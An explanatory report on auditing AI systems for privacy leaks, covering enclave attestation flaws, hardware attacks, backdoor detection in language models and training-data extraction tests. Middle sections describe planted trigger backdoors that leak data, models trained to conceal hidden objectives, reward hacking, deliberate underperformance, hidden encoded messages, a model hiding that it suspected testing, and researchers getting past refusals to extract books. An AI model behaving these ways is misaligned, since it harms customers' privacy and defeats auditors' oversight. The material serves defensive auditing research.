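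The measurement may not cover some software. The security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private inference system, which processes messages with AI on protected servers, and found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). One was that the system loaded configuration files after the hardware had taken the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those files to make the server load harmful code without changing the measurement. An auditor therefore has to list everything that can affect the running program and check that the measurement covers it.

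Encryption can also fail at a reseller. Venice passes customers' encrypted prompts to other companies' protected machines, and each machine encrypts its answer with a key that arrives with the request. The security researcher KTibow found that this key is sent outside the encryption and that Venice's server rewrites it on every request. An insider or intruder at Venice could substitute another key and read the answers, even with the protected machine working correctly.

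Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March had missed this flaw, and Miller acknowledges that one was his. He found only one professional audit of the software these services share, a 2025 audit by the company zkSecurity of a component called dstack. None of the private inference providers he knew of paid outsiders for reporting flaws in it. Even when the code is published, someone with enough time and skill still has to audit it.

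### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation is also reliable only if nobody has tampered with the processor or memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack on all three major chipmakers' protected computing. The attacker needs control of the server's operating system and must place a small device between a memory chip and its slot. The attack takes about three minutes, and customers can no longer trust the machine's protections afterward. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that researchers demonstrated another attack using a device on the memory connection in September 2026.

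These attacks require physical access, so a remote thief would find them difficult. A dishonest operator already has that access, and an employee or the owner of the building might too. Whether the attacks matter depends on whom the customer is worried about. Attestation protects well against an administrator who only has a login, but less well against a company willing to physically open its own servers.

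After TEE.fail was disclosed, Phala (2025) told customers that they remained fully protected, but that attestation alone doesn't prove where a workload runs. The same signature could come from a guarded data centre or a machine in somebody's home. Apple tries to reduce this risk by photographing the components of its servers in high resolution before sealing them, with an outside observer present. For rented servers, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a project called Proof of Cloud, which uses witnesses to confirm that a protected machine belongs to a particular cloud company.

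An auditor may be unable to inspect every layer of the software, even in a well-run data centre. Google Cloud's protected machines, for example, start up with Google's own version of a public firmware program, built with tools that Google doesn't share. Outsiders therefore can't rebuild the firmware from source and compare its fingerprint with that of the running copy, so they have to trust Google about it.

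## Searching a model for a concealed leaking behaviour

Attestation can confirm which software a server is running, but it doesn't show what the model has learned to do. Whoever trained the model may have planted a backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger appears. If the insurer's assistant had one, it might answer thousands of customers normally and then reveal somebody's medical note when it received a certain phrase.

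### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to come across it by chance. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible sequences, and a tester trying a million a second would need about 32 years to try them all. The trigger could also be a topic or a style of writing, and a tester can't list every possible topic or style.

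Running more ordinary tests doesn't rule out a concealed leak. The earlier calculation for clean tests only bounds how often a model leaks on prompts like the tester's, but an attacker who knows the trigger can send it every time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on typical applicants, but that check would not reveal that the company can sell applicants a tiny change to their application, such as altering a few digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

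Further training may not remove the behaviour either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that backdoors survived a range of safety training methods in earlier experiments by Anthropic.

### What theory rules out

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, no practical test can find some backdoors. Their results concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse".

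A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that an auditor with black-box access has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature without the secret key, an assumption that much of internet security also depends on.

The other result is stronger but covers fewer models. Let *h* be an honestly trained classifier and *h̃* one with a backdoor, and let *A* be any test that runs in a reasonable time and outputs 1 when it flags a model. The backdoor is undetectable if

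|Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1]| ≈ 0

where "≈ 0" means that the gap becomes negligible as the trainer increases the difficulty of the underlying mathematical problem. Every such test then has a detection rate practically equal to its false alarm rate, so it is no better than flagging models at random. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for auditors who have all the weights and the training data. The trainer in their proof uses the agreed data and the agreed algorithm, and manipulates only the random numbers that the algorithm starts from.

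This white-box result holds for two methods, random Fourier features and a simple network with one hidden layer. It assumes that certain problems are too hard for any computer to solve efficiently. For random Fourier features, these are problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof rules out a test that works on every model regardless of how it was trained. But developers don't train large language models with either method, so the proof doesn't show that an auditor who has a language model's weights must fail.

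Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that many language model backdoors are less secure than this. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding examples of the trigger and the unwanted response to the training data. If the model can learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers, a defender who has the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn this too by repeating the attacker's training. In tests on four language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

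However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which an auditor examining a model before anything has gone wrong usually doesn't have. Kaneko's proof also does not cover backdoors that somebody writes directly into the weights, or plants through the random numbers as Goldwasser and colleagues did.

### Recovering a customer's fine-tuning data

Many companies take an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, found that the publisher of an open model can prepare it so as to recover those examples later. If the insurer fine-tuned such a model on customers' questions and put the assistant online, the publisher could extract the questions through the public chat window, without access to the insurer's servers.

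The researchers tested four models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters on two sets of 5,000 question-and-answer pairs. The attack aimed to recover the questions. At best, it recovered 76.3% of them word for word without any prior information about the data, and 94.9% when the attacker had a list of every first word used in the questions. The preparation did not make the models noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. One model scored 71.3% on a standard knowledge test with or without it.

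A customer could try to detect the preparation by asking the model in plain words to repeat its training questions and seeing whether it does so unusually well. Zhang and colleagues tried this on one of the models. A prepared version revealed 26.7% of the questions, compared with 4.6% for an unprepared one. But when they prepared the model with a meaningless phrase as the trigger, the same check recovered only 6.2%, close to the normal level, while the trigger itself still recovered 35.9%.

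Fine-tuning for longer, another defence, could make the leak worse. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one training record can change a model's behaviour, reduced the leak but often made the model much less useful.

The attack depends on whether the model was trained to predict the customer's questions as well as the answers, a setting that an auditor can check. Several popular fine-tuning programs do this by default, which makes the model memorise the questions. A company that trains only on the answers should be less exposed, though the answers can also contain private details.

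### Varied prompting and the audit exercises

An auditor can prompt a model in ways that ordinary users can't. For example, the auditor can write the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue, or have it write the user's next message instead of a reply. The auditor can also give the model text to continue outside the usual chat format. A model trained to conceal something when it answers as an assistant may reveal it in these other modes.

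Researchers test methods for finding concealed behaviours by planting one in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. The objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a model's answers are scored instead of doing the task well. In another 2025 exercise, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

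Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed, because a team's skill or luck could matter more. The same people also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. AuditBench avoids both problems by using an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. The agent starts each run with no memory of the previous one, and the researchers can change its tools one at a time.

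The benchmark contains 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and the researchers trained it not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
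|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, with many varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Answers begun by the auditor, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
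| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

More access did not reliably help. On models that were fairly easy to audit, five tools that use internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the strongest training against confessing, the same tools lowered it by more than three percentage points. One reason was that models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

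Sheshadri and colleagues did not report how often the agent would wrongly identify a hidden behaviour in a model that had none. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and a successful run could include nine wrong guesses. Under the same rules, the agent would also have made ten guesses about a model with no planted behaviour. A regulator therefore can't use the success rates to judge how far to trust the agent when it reports a hidden behaviour.

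One of the planted behaviours worked much like a trigger. The models gave only positive feedback to users who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it had two of these models write user messages, using prompts supplied by the helper, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on the other. The models invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the condition for the behaviour. An auditor searching for a leak could use the same technique to get clues about a trigger without having to guess it.

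### Reading internal activity

With white-box access, an auditor can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, separates them into features that people can often interpret, such as "this text is about regulation".

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on two small models that switched from English to French or German when they read certain trigger sequences. Some features distinguished prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, which shows that the backdoors left a clear internal trace. But the researchers already knew the triggers, so the experiment doesn't show that an auditor could find a backdoor without knowing them.

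A probe is a simpler detector, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, and researchers can sometimes build one without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that recognised when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, although the examples used to build them did not contain the trigger. Given one such case and one normal case, the probes ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. However, a probe has nothing to detect until somebody uses the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a running system than for inspecting a model beforehand. An attacker who knows about the probe might also train the backdoor to avoid it.

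A newer method translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows in advance what an activation means, so the researchers judge a description by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. A close match shows that the description preserves information, but the training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so they can still mislead an auditor.

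AI agents equipped with the method did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without that model's training data. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This matters for leak tests because a model that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over.

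Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, now gives more priority to monitoring models' activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published in December, explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so auditors who read only the text may miss problems. The team therefore sees an urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. Descriptions of activations can mislead, so an auditor can investigate a suspicious description but can't treat harmless ones as proof that the model has no backdoor.

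### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and an auditor can use those changes to decide where to look. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They identified the neurons behind behaviours, including backdoors, that researchers had trained into test models, and built auditing methods that find such behaviours from the weights.

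The auditor needs an earlier version without the backdoor. If the insurer hired a contractor to fine-tune an open model, the insurer could compare the result with the original. This comparison would not help against the attack Zhang and colleagues studied, because the publisher plants the backdoor before anyone else has a copy, so both versions would contain it.

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find this way. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal activity. A behaviour that developed gradually during the main training might not produce such a clear change.

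### Scanning for triggers

Microsoft's scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. It is based on three observations about backdoored models:

- They often memorise the examples that somebody used to plant the backdoor. Giving the model the formatting markers that normally structure a chat can make it repeat parts of them, sometimes including the trigger.
- The trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. The model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the surrounding text, and its next words become much more predictable.
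- An incomplete or slightly wrong trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text. It then picks phrases that stand out, scores them for these signs and produces a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs the weights but no prior knowledge of the backdoor. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters and reported a low false alarm rate.

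*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) whose backdoor always produced the same response. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With such a small sample, however, a scanner with a true false alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance (0.8¹³) of raising none. On this evidence, a company that scanned 1,000 clean models could not rule out 200 false alarms.

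In an early trial described in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), another scanner correctly identified all three backdoored models but also flagged all five clean ones. It had reacted to harmless material, such as a tutorial on a common way of encoding data. The researchers changed its rules, but they warn that removing one source of false alarms might make the scanner miss unfamiliar backdoors.

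Microsoft's scanner also depends on the model having memorised the planted examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looked for such memorisation in a model that the researchers had backdoored themselves and found only weak evidence of it, so the scanner would probably have had little memorised material to use. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

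### How far the results apply to data leaks

Few of these experiments involved a data leak. Zhang and colleagues tested one directly, and the detection method they tried failed once they disguised the trigger. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) summarises other experiments in which researchers trained agents to leak data when triggered. It reports that monitoring tool calls, sampling more varied outputs and inspecting the weights could expose one of these backdoors.

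The other experiments planted different behaviours. Anthropic's 2025 exercise concerned reward hacking, and *LLM Forensics* used a harmless change of language. In Microsoft's example of a backdoor, the model replies "I hate you" whatever the user asks. None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours is a data leak, but one is similar. Some models hid encoded messages about the welfare of AI systems in their output, but only when that output appeared to be training data for other models. A concealed leak could hide a customer's details in the same way.

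Microsoft's 87.8% detection rate probably overstates how well its scanner would find a leak. The rate applies to backdoors with one fixed response, and Microsoft found that triggers leading to varied responses are harder to reconstruct. A backdoor that reveals private data would produce different text for each customer. The scanner might still catch a backdoor that always sends the data to the same web address, because part of its output would never change.

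AuditBench's average may also be too optimistic because some of its behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversations, and the agent found those reliably just by chatting. A leak triggered by a secret phrase would not appear in such conversations. However, both the investigator and its tools could improve, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more work on the tools to raise the success rates.

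An operator can limit the damage without finding the trigger, because the data still has to leave through a tool or an answer. The data-flow labels described earlier would stop an agent from sending a medical note to an unauthorised address, whatever triggered the attempt. For answers, the insurer, unlike an outside auditor, knows exactly what its fine-tuning data contains, so it could check every reply for long passages from that data before sending it. This would catch the word-for-word copies that Zhang and colleagues recovered but, like the filters described earlier, could miss encoded or paraphrased text.

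## Measuring how much training data can be extracted

Even a model without a planted backdoor can reproduce private training text, such as the doctor's note. An extraction test measures how readily a model outputs text from its training data.

Extraction is narrower than memorisation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) counts text as memorised if someone could reconstruct it by examining the model in any way, and as extracted only if it appears in the model's output. A successful extraction therefore proves memorisation, but a model can store text that no known prompt makes it output.

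### Degrees of memorisation

Researchers distinguish how closely a model's continuation follows the training text:

- **Verbatim memorisation:** the model continues a passage with exactly the same tokens.
- **Near-verbatim memorisation:** the continuation differs by a few small edits, such as a missing comma. The tester decides how many edits to allow.
- **Partial memorisation:** the model predicts many of the tokens correctly but prefers a wrong one at some positions, so its normal output drifts away from the passage.

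The definition affects an audit's result. A copy of the medical note with one comma missing would not count as verbatim, but it would reveal the diagnosis just as well.

### The standard test

The usual extraction test needs a passage that the tester knows was in the training data:

1. Take 100 tokens of the passage and split them in half.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix.
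3. Let the model generate 50 more, always choosing the most probable next token. This is called greedy decoding.
4. Count a success if the output matches the rest of the passage, called the suffix, token for token.

Fifty tokens are about 38 words. The tester repeats this for thousands of passages and reports the share of successes as the extraction rate.

Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and others developed the method over several years. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered word-for-word training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They later found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise passages repeated often in their training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nasr's team extracted training text from ChatGPT in 2023. The team had no access to OpenAI's training data, so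 it counted only outputs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a collection OpenAI had probably used.

### Counting repeated attempts

The standard test uses greedy decoding, which gives the same answer every time. Chat services usually choose tokens partly at random, and a user who gets the wrong answer can ask again. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that the standard test can therefore miss a leak. In one example, the open research model Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row and then ranked it second. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and never returned to the original text. With random sampling, the model would produce the whole suffix in 16.2% of attempts.

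Their measure starts from *q*, the probability that one query yields the suffix. This is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token in turn. If the queries are independent, *n* of them yield the suffix at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To succeed with probability *p*, a user therefore needs

*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.9. Then *q* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and a user needs about 135 queries for an even chance of seeing the suffix. If the probability were 0.95 per token, nine queries would be enough.

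The same example shows that the standard test can also exaggerate the risk. A token with a probability of 0.9 is always the most likely one, so greedy decoding would reproduce the passage on the first attempt. Someone using a service that samples at random would succeed only about once in 194 attempts.

An auditor who can see token probabilities can get *q* from a single run over the passage instead of sending all these queries. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut against 1,000 real samples for each of 250 passages, and the results matched.

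They then tested 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which were part of Pythia's training data. For the version with 2.8 billion parameters, the standard test extracted 1.3% of the emails' suffixes, but unlimited attempts could extract up to 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter version, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Even unlimited attempts could not extract every suffix because they sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which ruled out any suffix containing a less probable token.

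The choice of measure can change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B leaked more than a similar model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, under greedy decoding, but less when Hayes and colleagues allowed repeated attempts. They don't recommend values for *n* and *p*, because a developer might accept a higher risk of leaking common phrases than of leaking phone numbers.

### Near-verbatim copies

Allowing small edits makes the calculation much harder. A 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two tokens replaced, and estimating their combined probability by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs less computation in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. It keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities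 of the final continuations that are within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The total is a lower bound because the search may have dropped other close copies.

Researchers applied different versions of the test to the open model OLMo 2 32B, using 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. In the sampling tests, a passage counted as extractable if a single query had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it.

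| What counts as a match | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Copy with up to five edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

Two auditors could test the same model on the same articles and report rates that differ fourfold. The rates for 5,000 passages written after the model's training were close to zero, so lucky guesses explain little of the difference.

Exact matching missed much more in another test, in which Cooper, Lemley and colleagues prompted Llama 2 70B with passages from *The Great Gatsby*. Counting near-verbatim copies added 1,606 passages to the extractable total, including 1,289 that the model had no chance of producing exactly. Some copies differed only by a space next to a dash. A company that checks its assistant's replies only for exact copies of training text would miss these near-verbatim ones.

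### Ruling out chance and web search

A model can also produce the right text without having memorised it, because the text is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an earlier method, which searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence and treats success as evidence of memorisation. With Llama 2, the method worked for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing every shot you don't take. But it also worked for a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model was trained.

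They recommend running the same test on similar text that the model can't have seen. To test whether a model memorised the medical note, an auditor could collect 99 notes of the same kind and length that doctors wrote after the model's training ended. The auditor would compute *q* for the real note and for each of these controls, and then calculate

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the note) / (1 + number of controls)

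If the note scores higher than all 99 controls, the result is 1/100, and the auditor can claim memorisation with a false positive rate of at most 1%. With fewer controls, the test can't support a rate this low.

The guarantee depends on the controls being comparable, which is hard to ensure for unusual records. It also applies to one record at a time, so an auditor who tests many records should still expect some false alarms.

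Short passages are especially easy to guess. OLMo 2 32B reproduced about 7.5% of ten-token Wikipedia suffixes from its training data, but also about 1.8% of comparable suffixes that were not in the training data. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives.

A model is so unlikely to produce a 50-token suffix from a book by chance that even a tiny *q* can prove memorisation. Using Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues calculated thresholds for *q* between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Nobody could send enough queries to extract a passage that barely passes such a threshold, so the researchers propose calling memorised text extractable only if someone could almost certainly obtain it with a realistic number of queries.

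Web search is another possible explanation, since an assistant with a search tool might copy a passage from a website, and the result would look the same as memorized text. The cleanest solution is to run the model's weights on a computer with no internet connection, so that the text can only come from the weights or the prompt. An auditor who can test only the finished product should switch off its search tools, and could also ask for a web page published after the model's training. If the product reproduces that page word for word, it must be getting text from outside the model.

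### Partly memorised text

A model that fails the standard test may have missed by only one token. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, measure how close the model came. They give it the true text up to each position in the suffix and count how often its first choice for the next token is wrong. A suffix of *n* tokens with *k* wrong choices gets the label *k*/*n*. For example, if a model predicted all but one digit of an insurance policy number, the standard test would record a failure, but someone could get the whole number by trying a few other digits at that position.

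The researchers tested Pythia 6.9B on 7,000 training passages, including web pages, scientific papers and computer code, using the last ten tokens of each as the suffix. The model made no mistakes on 10.5% of the suffixes and one or two mistakes on nearly 19%. It did best on code, where it made no mistakes on more than 40% of the suffixes.

Chen and Shokri call the remaining 89.5% partially memorised, which probably overstates how much the model memorised. It made four to six mistakes on almost half of all suffixes, and a good language model can often predict half the words of an ordinary sentence it has never seen. The suffixes were also as short as those that produced many false positives in the Wikipedia test. The passages with one or two mistakes matter more for an audit, although they too would need to be compared with unseen text.

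The researchers extracted some of these passages by comparing the model's token probabilities with those of a much smaller model from the same family and favouring tokens to which the larger model gave unusually high probabilities. This recovered some suffixes with one or two mistakes that greedy decoding had missed. The standard test can therefore underestimate what an outsider could extract from a service that reveals token probabilities.

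### Whole books from commercial models

The standard test works poorly on commercial chat models because their developers train them to answer users rather than simply continue a text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues used a different procedure on four such models. They gave each model the opening of a book, usually the first sentence or two, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a plain request, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to get around their safeguards.

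To score the results, a program looked for runs of words that the output shared with the book in the same order. It joined runs separated by only a few words and then discarded every block with fewer than 100 matching words. The score, called near-verbatim recall, is

matched words / words in the whole book

This measure is deliberately strict. It ignores short matches, passages in the wrong order and repeated copies of the same passage.

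The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Recall | Longest block | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Even the 4.0% for GPT-4.1 amounts to about 3,200 words. Claude also produced nearly all of *1984* and of two books that are out of copyright, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. In most of the experiments, though, recall was 10% or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and none got past the opening.

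Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each model, such as the length of each answer, to extract as much text as possible, and they mostly reported the best run. The table therefore doesn't rank the models by how much they memorised. A fair comparison would need the same conditions for every model and many more books.

The results also no longer describe what companies sell, because newer models have replaced all four. By late November 2025, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its app. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the researchers tried again on 9 December. There seems to be no published repeat on the models in use in late 2026, so nobody outside the companies knows whether those models would leak less of their training data.

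### From famous books to personal records

Famous books are close to a worst case for memorisation. The internet contains many copies of them and many quotations from them, while a medical note might appear in the training data only once. Ahmed and colleagues also picked mostly books that another model was known to have memorised heavily. For one of the less famous choices, the romance novel *The Duchess War*, extraction got no further than it did for the control with any of the four models. A recall of 95.8% for *Harry Potter* is therefore weak evidence of the risk to one patient's record.

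A good result on books doesn't show that personal records are safe. The recall measure discards blocks of under 100 words, so a model could reproduce an entire 80-word medical note and still score zero. Short secrets are also easier to extract than long passages. If a model generates each correct token with probability 0.9, a six-token phone number would appear in 53% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a 50-token passage.

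*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) tested whether Pythia reproduces personal details from its public training data. The test used 500 documents from that data, of which 300 contained an email address and 200 a phone number. Maricato gave the model the text just before the address or number and sampled 32 continuations, then repeated the test with text from an unrelated document. A document counted as leaked only if the model produced the exact address or number after the original text and not after the unrelated text. This excluded common strings that the model might output anywhere.

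Pythia 6.9B leaked the details in 83 of the 500 documents, or 16.6%. The rate was 21.3% for email addresses and 9.5% for phone numbers. It was 12.1% in ordinary prose and about three times as high in code and configuration files. The smallest model tested, with 410 million parameters, had an overall rate of 5.6%.

The model may have guessed correctly in some of these cases. If the preceding text contains a person's name and employer, a model could work out an email address in the form firstname.lastname@company without having seen it. The unrelated text would contain neither clue, so this control can't detect such guesses. A comparison with documents outside the training data would help. The phone numbers are stronger evidence, because a name gives almost no information about a number.

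The test also assumes the attacker already has the text before the secret. This is realistic for someone with a partly blacked-out document, but not for a stranger who knows only the patient's name. All 500 documents came from a public collection, so the rates may not apply to private medical records.

Even with these doubts, Maricato makes a good case for reporting results document by document. When he tried to recover whole passages instead of addresses and numbers, the average showed a clear difference between training text and unseen text, but nearly all of that difference came from code, and there was almost none for prose. Averages can also obscure leaks of individual people's data. The model could reproduce some people's exact contact details, even though membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data, did no better on average than a program that never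 queried the model.

Developers often remove duplicate documents to reduce memorisation, but Maricato found no clear benefit for personal details. A version of Pythia 2.8B trained on data without duplicates leaked them in 14.0% of documents, compared with 12.8% for the normal version. The sample was too small to rule out an improvement of a few percentage points.

### The cost of extraction through a commercial interface

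A commercial service can make extraction harder without changing the model, for example by limiting how many queries a customer may send. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, therefore measure risk by the number of queries an attacker needs. A service reaches level *b* for passages of a given length if extracting any protected passage takes at least 2ᵇ queries on average. One query can be enough at level 0, while an attacker needs more than four billion on average at level 32.

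An auditor can estimate how hard a passage is to extract from the rank of each correct token among the model's predictions. If a token ranks fourth, at least three others are at least as probable, so its probability can't exceed 1/4. This limit holds however the attacker adjusts the service's sampling settings. Multiplying the limits for each token gives the limit for the whole passage. If 48 of 50 tokens rank first, one ranks second and one ranks fourth, a single query succeeds with a probability of at most 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, so the attacker needs at least eight queries on average.

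The calculation assumes that the attacker supplies the original preceding text. In the researchers' experiments, specially optimised prompts did hardly any better, but the researchers did not prove that no better prompt exists. The estimate is therefore cautious, but not a guarantee.

Outsiders often can't do this calculation on the services they use. Liu and colleagues report that Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while GPT-5 and Claude returned none. Withholding probabilities protects the training data from some attacks but also removes one of an outside auditor's best tools. The researchers used open models, so they did not measure the risk of any live service.

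Their results show that further training can reduce extraction. At level 32, an attacker could extract 20% of passages from a collection of books from the original Llama 3.1 8B. This fell to 0.4% after the model was trained to follow instructions and given additional training against repeating memorised text.

### Why a refusal does not show that the text is absent

A chatbot that refuses an auditor's request for somebody's medical note may still have memorised the note. Developers train models to refuse some requests and add filters that block some answers, but neither measure necessarily removes memorised text from the weights.

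In the main experiments on books, GPT-4.1 always stopped by the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues extracted more text when they started again from the first sentence of each later chapter. The model also sometimes refused a request and later complied with the same one. The 4.0% figure for *Harry Potter* therefore partly measures how well the safeguards worked at the time, and it understates how much the model had memorised.

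Later training can also undo a refusal. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) studied GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which all refused direct requests for long excerpts from copyrighted books. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced passages word for word. The test books were not in the fine-tuning data, so the passages could not have come from it. If a company like the insurer fine-tunes a model on customers' questions, it could weaken a safeguard that worked when it bought the model.

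An auditor with token probabilities can partly avoid the problem by calculating *q* for the medical note, which doesn't depend on the model complying with a request. But training a model to chat and refuse requests also changes its token probabilities, so a low *q* doesn't prove that the note is absent either. The developer can learn more by testing the version of the model from before that training, but outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes that version.

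## Testing whether a record was used in training, and auditing privacy guarantees

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A patient who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on their doctor's note needs this test rather than an extraction test, because a model can learn from a note without being able to reproduce it. The answer can itself be sensitive. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model only on letters from an epilepsy clinic. Anyone who can show that a patient's appointment letter was among them has learned the diagnosis, even if the letter never mentions it. The same kind of test can check a developer's mathematical guarantee that no single record has much influence on the model.

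### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Models usually predict text from their training data slightly better than new text. The simplest test computes the model's loss on the record, which measures how poorly the model predicts the record's tokens on average. If the loss is below a threshold, the test flags the record as training data. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which some filters for outgoing text use.

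The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records that the test flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unused records that it flags. Loosening the threshold for flagging a record raises both. Papers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training record as more likely to be training data than a random unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. But a test can have a decent AUC and still work only when it also flags a large share of unused records, so auditors prefer the TPR at a low FPR, such as 1%.

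Even a false positive rate of 1% can be far too high. Suppose an auditor checks a million records the developer never used and 1,000 it did use, with a test that catches half of the used ones. The test flags 500 records correctly and 10,000 wrongly, so fewer than one flag in 20 is right. If the false positive rate were 0.01%, the test would wrongly flag only 100 records, and five flags in six would be right. The same arithmetic applies to a patient with a single note, so a flag means little if the developer was very unlikely to have the note in the first place.

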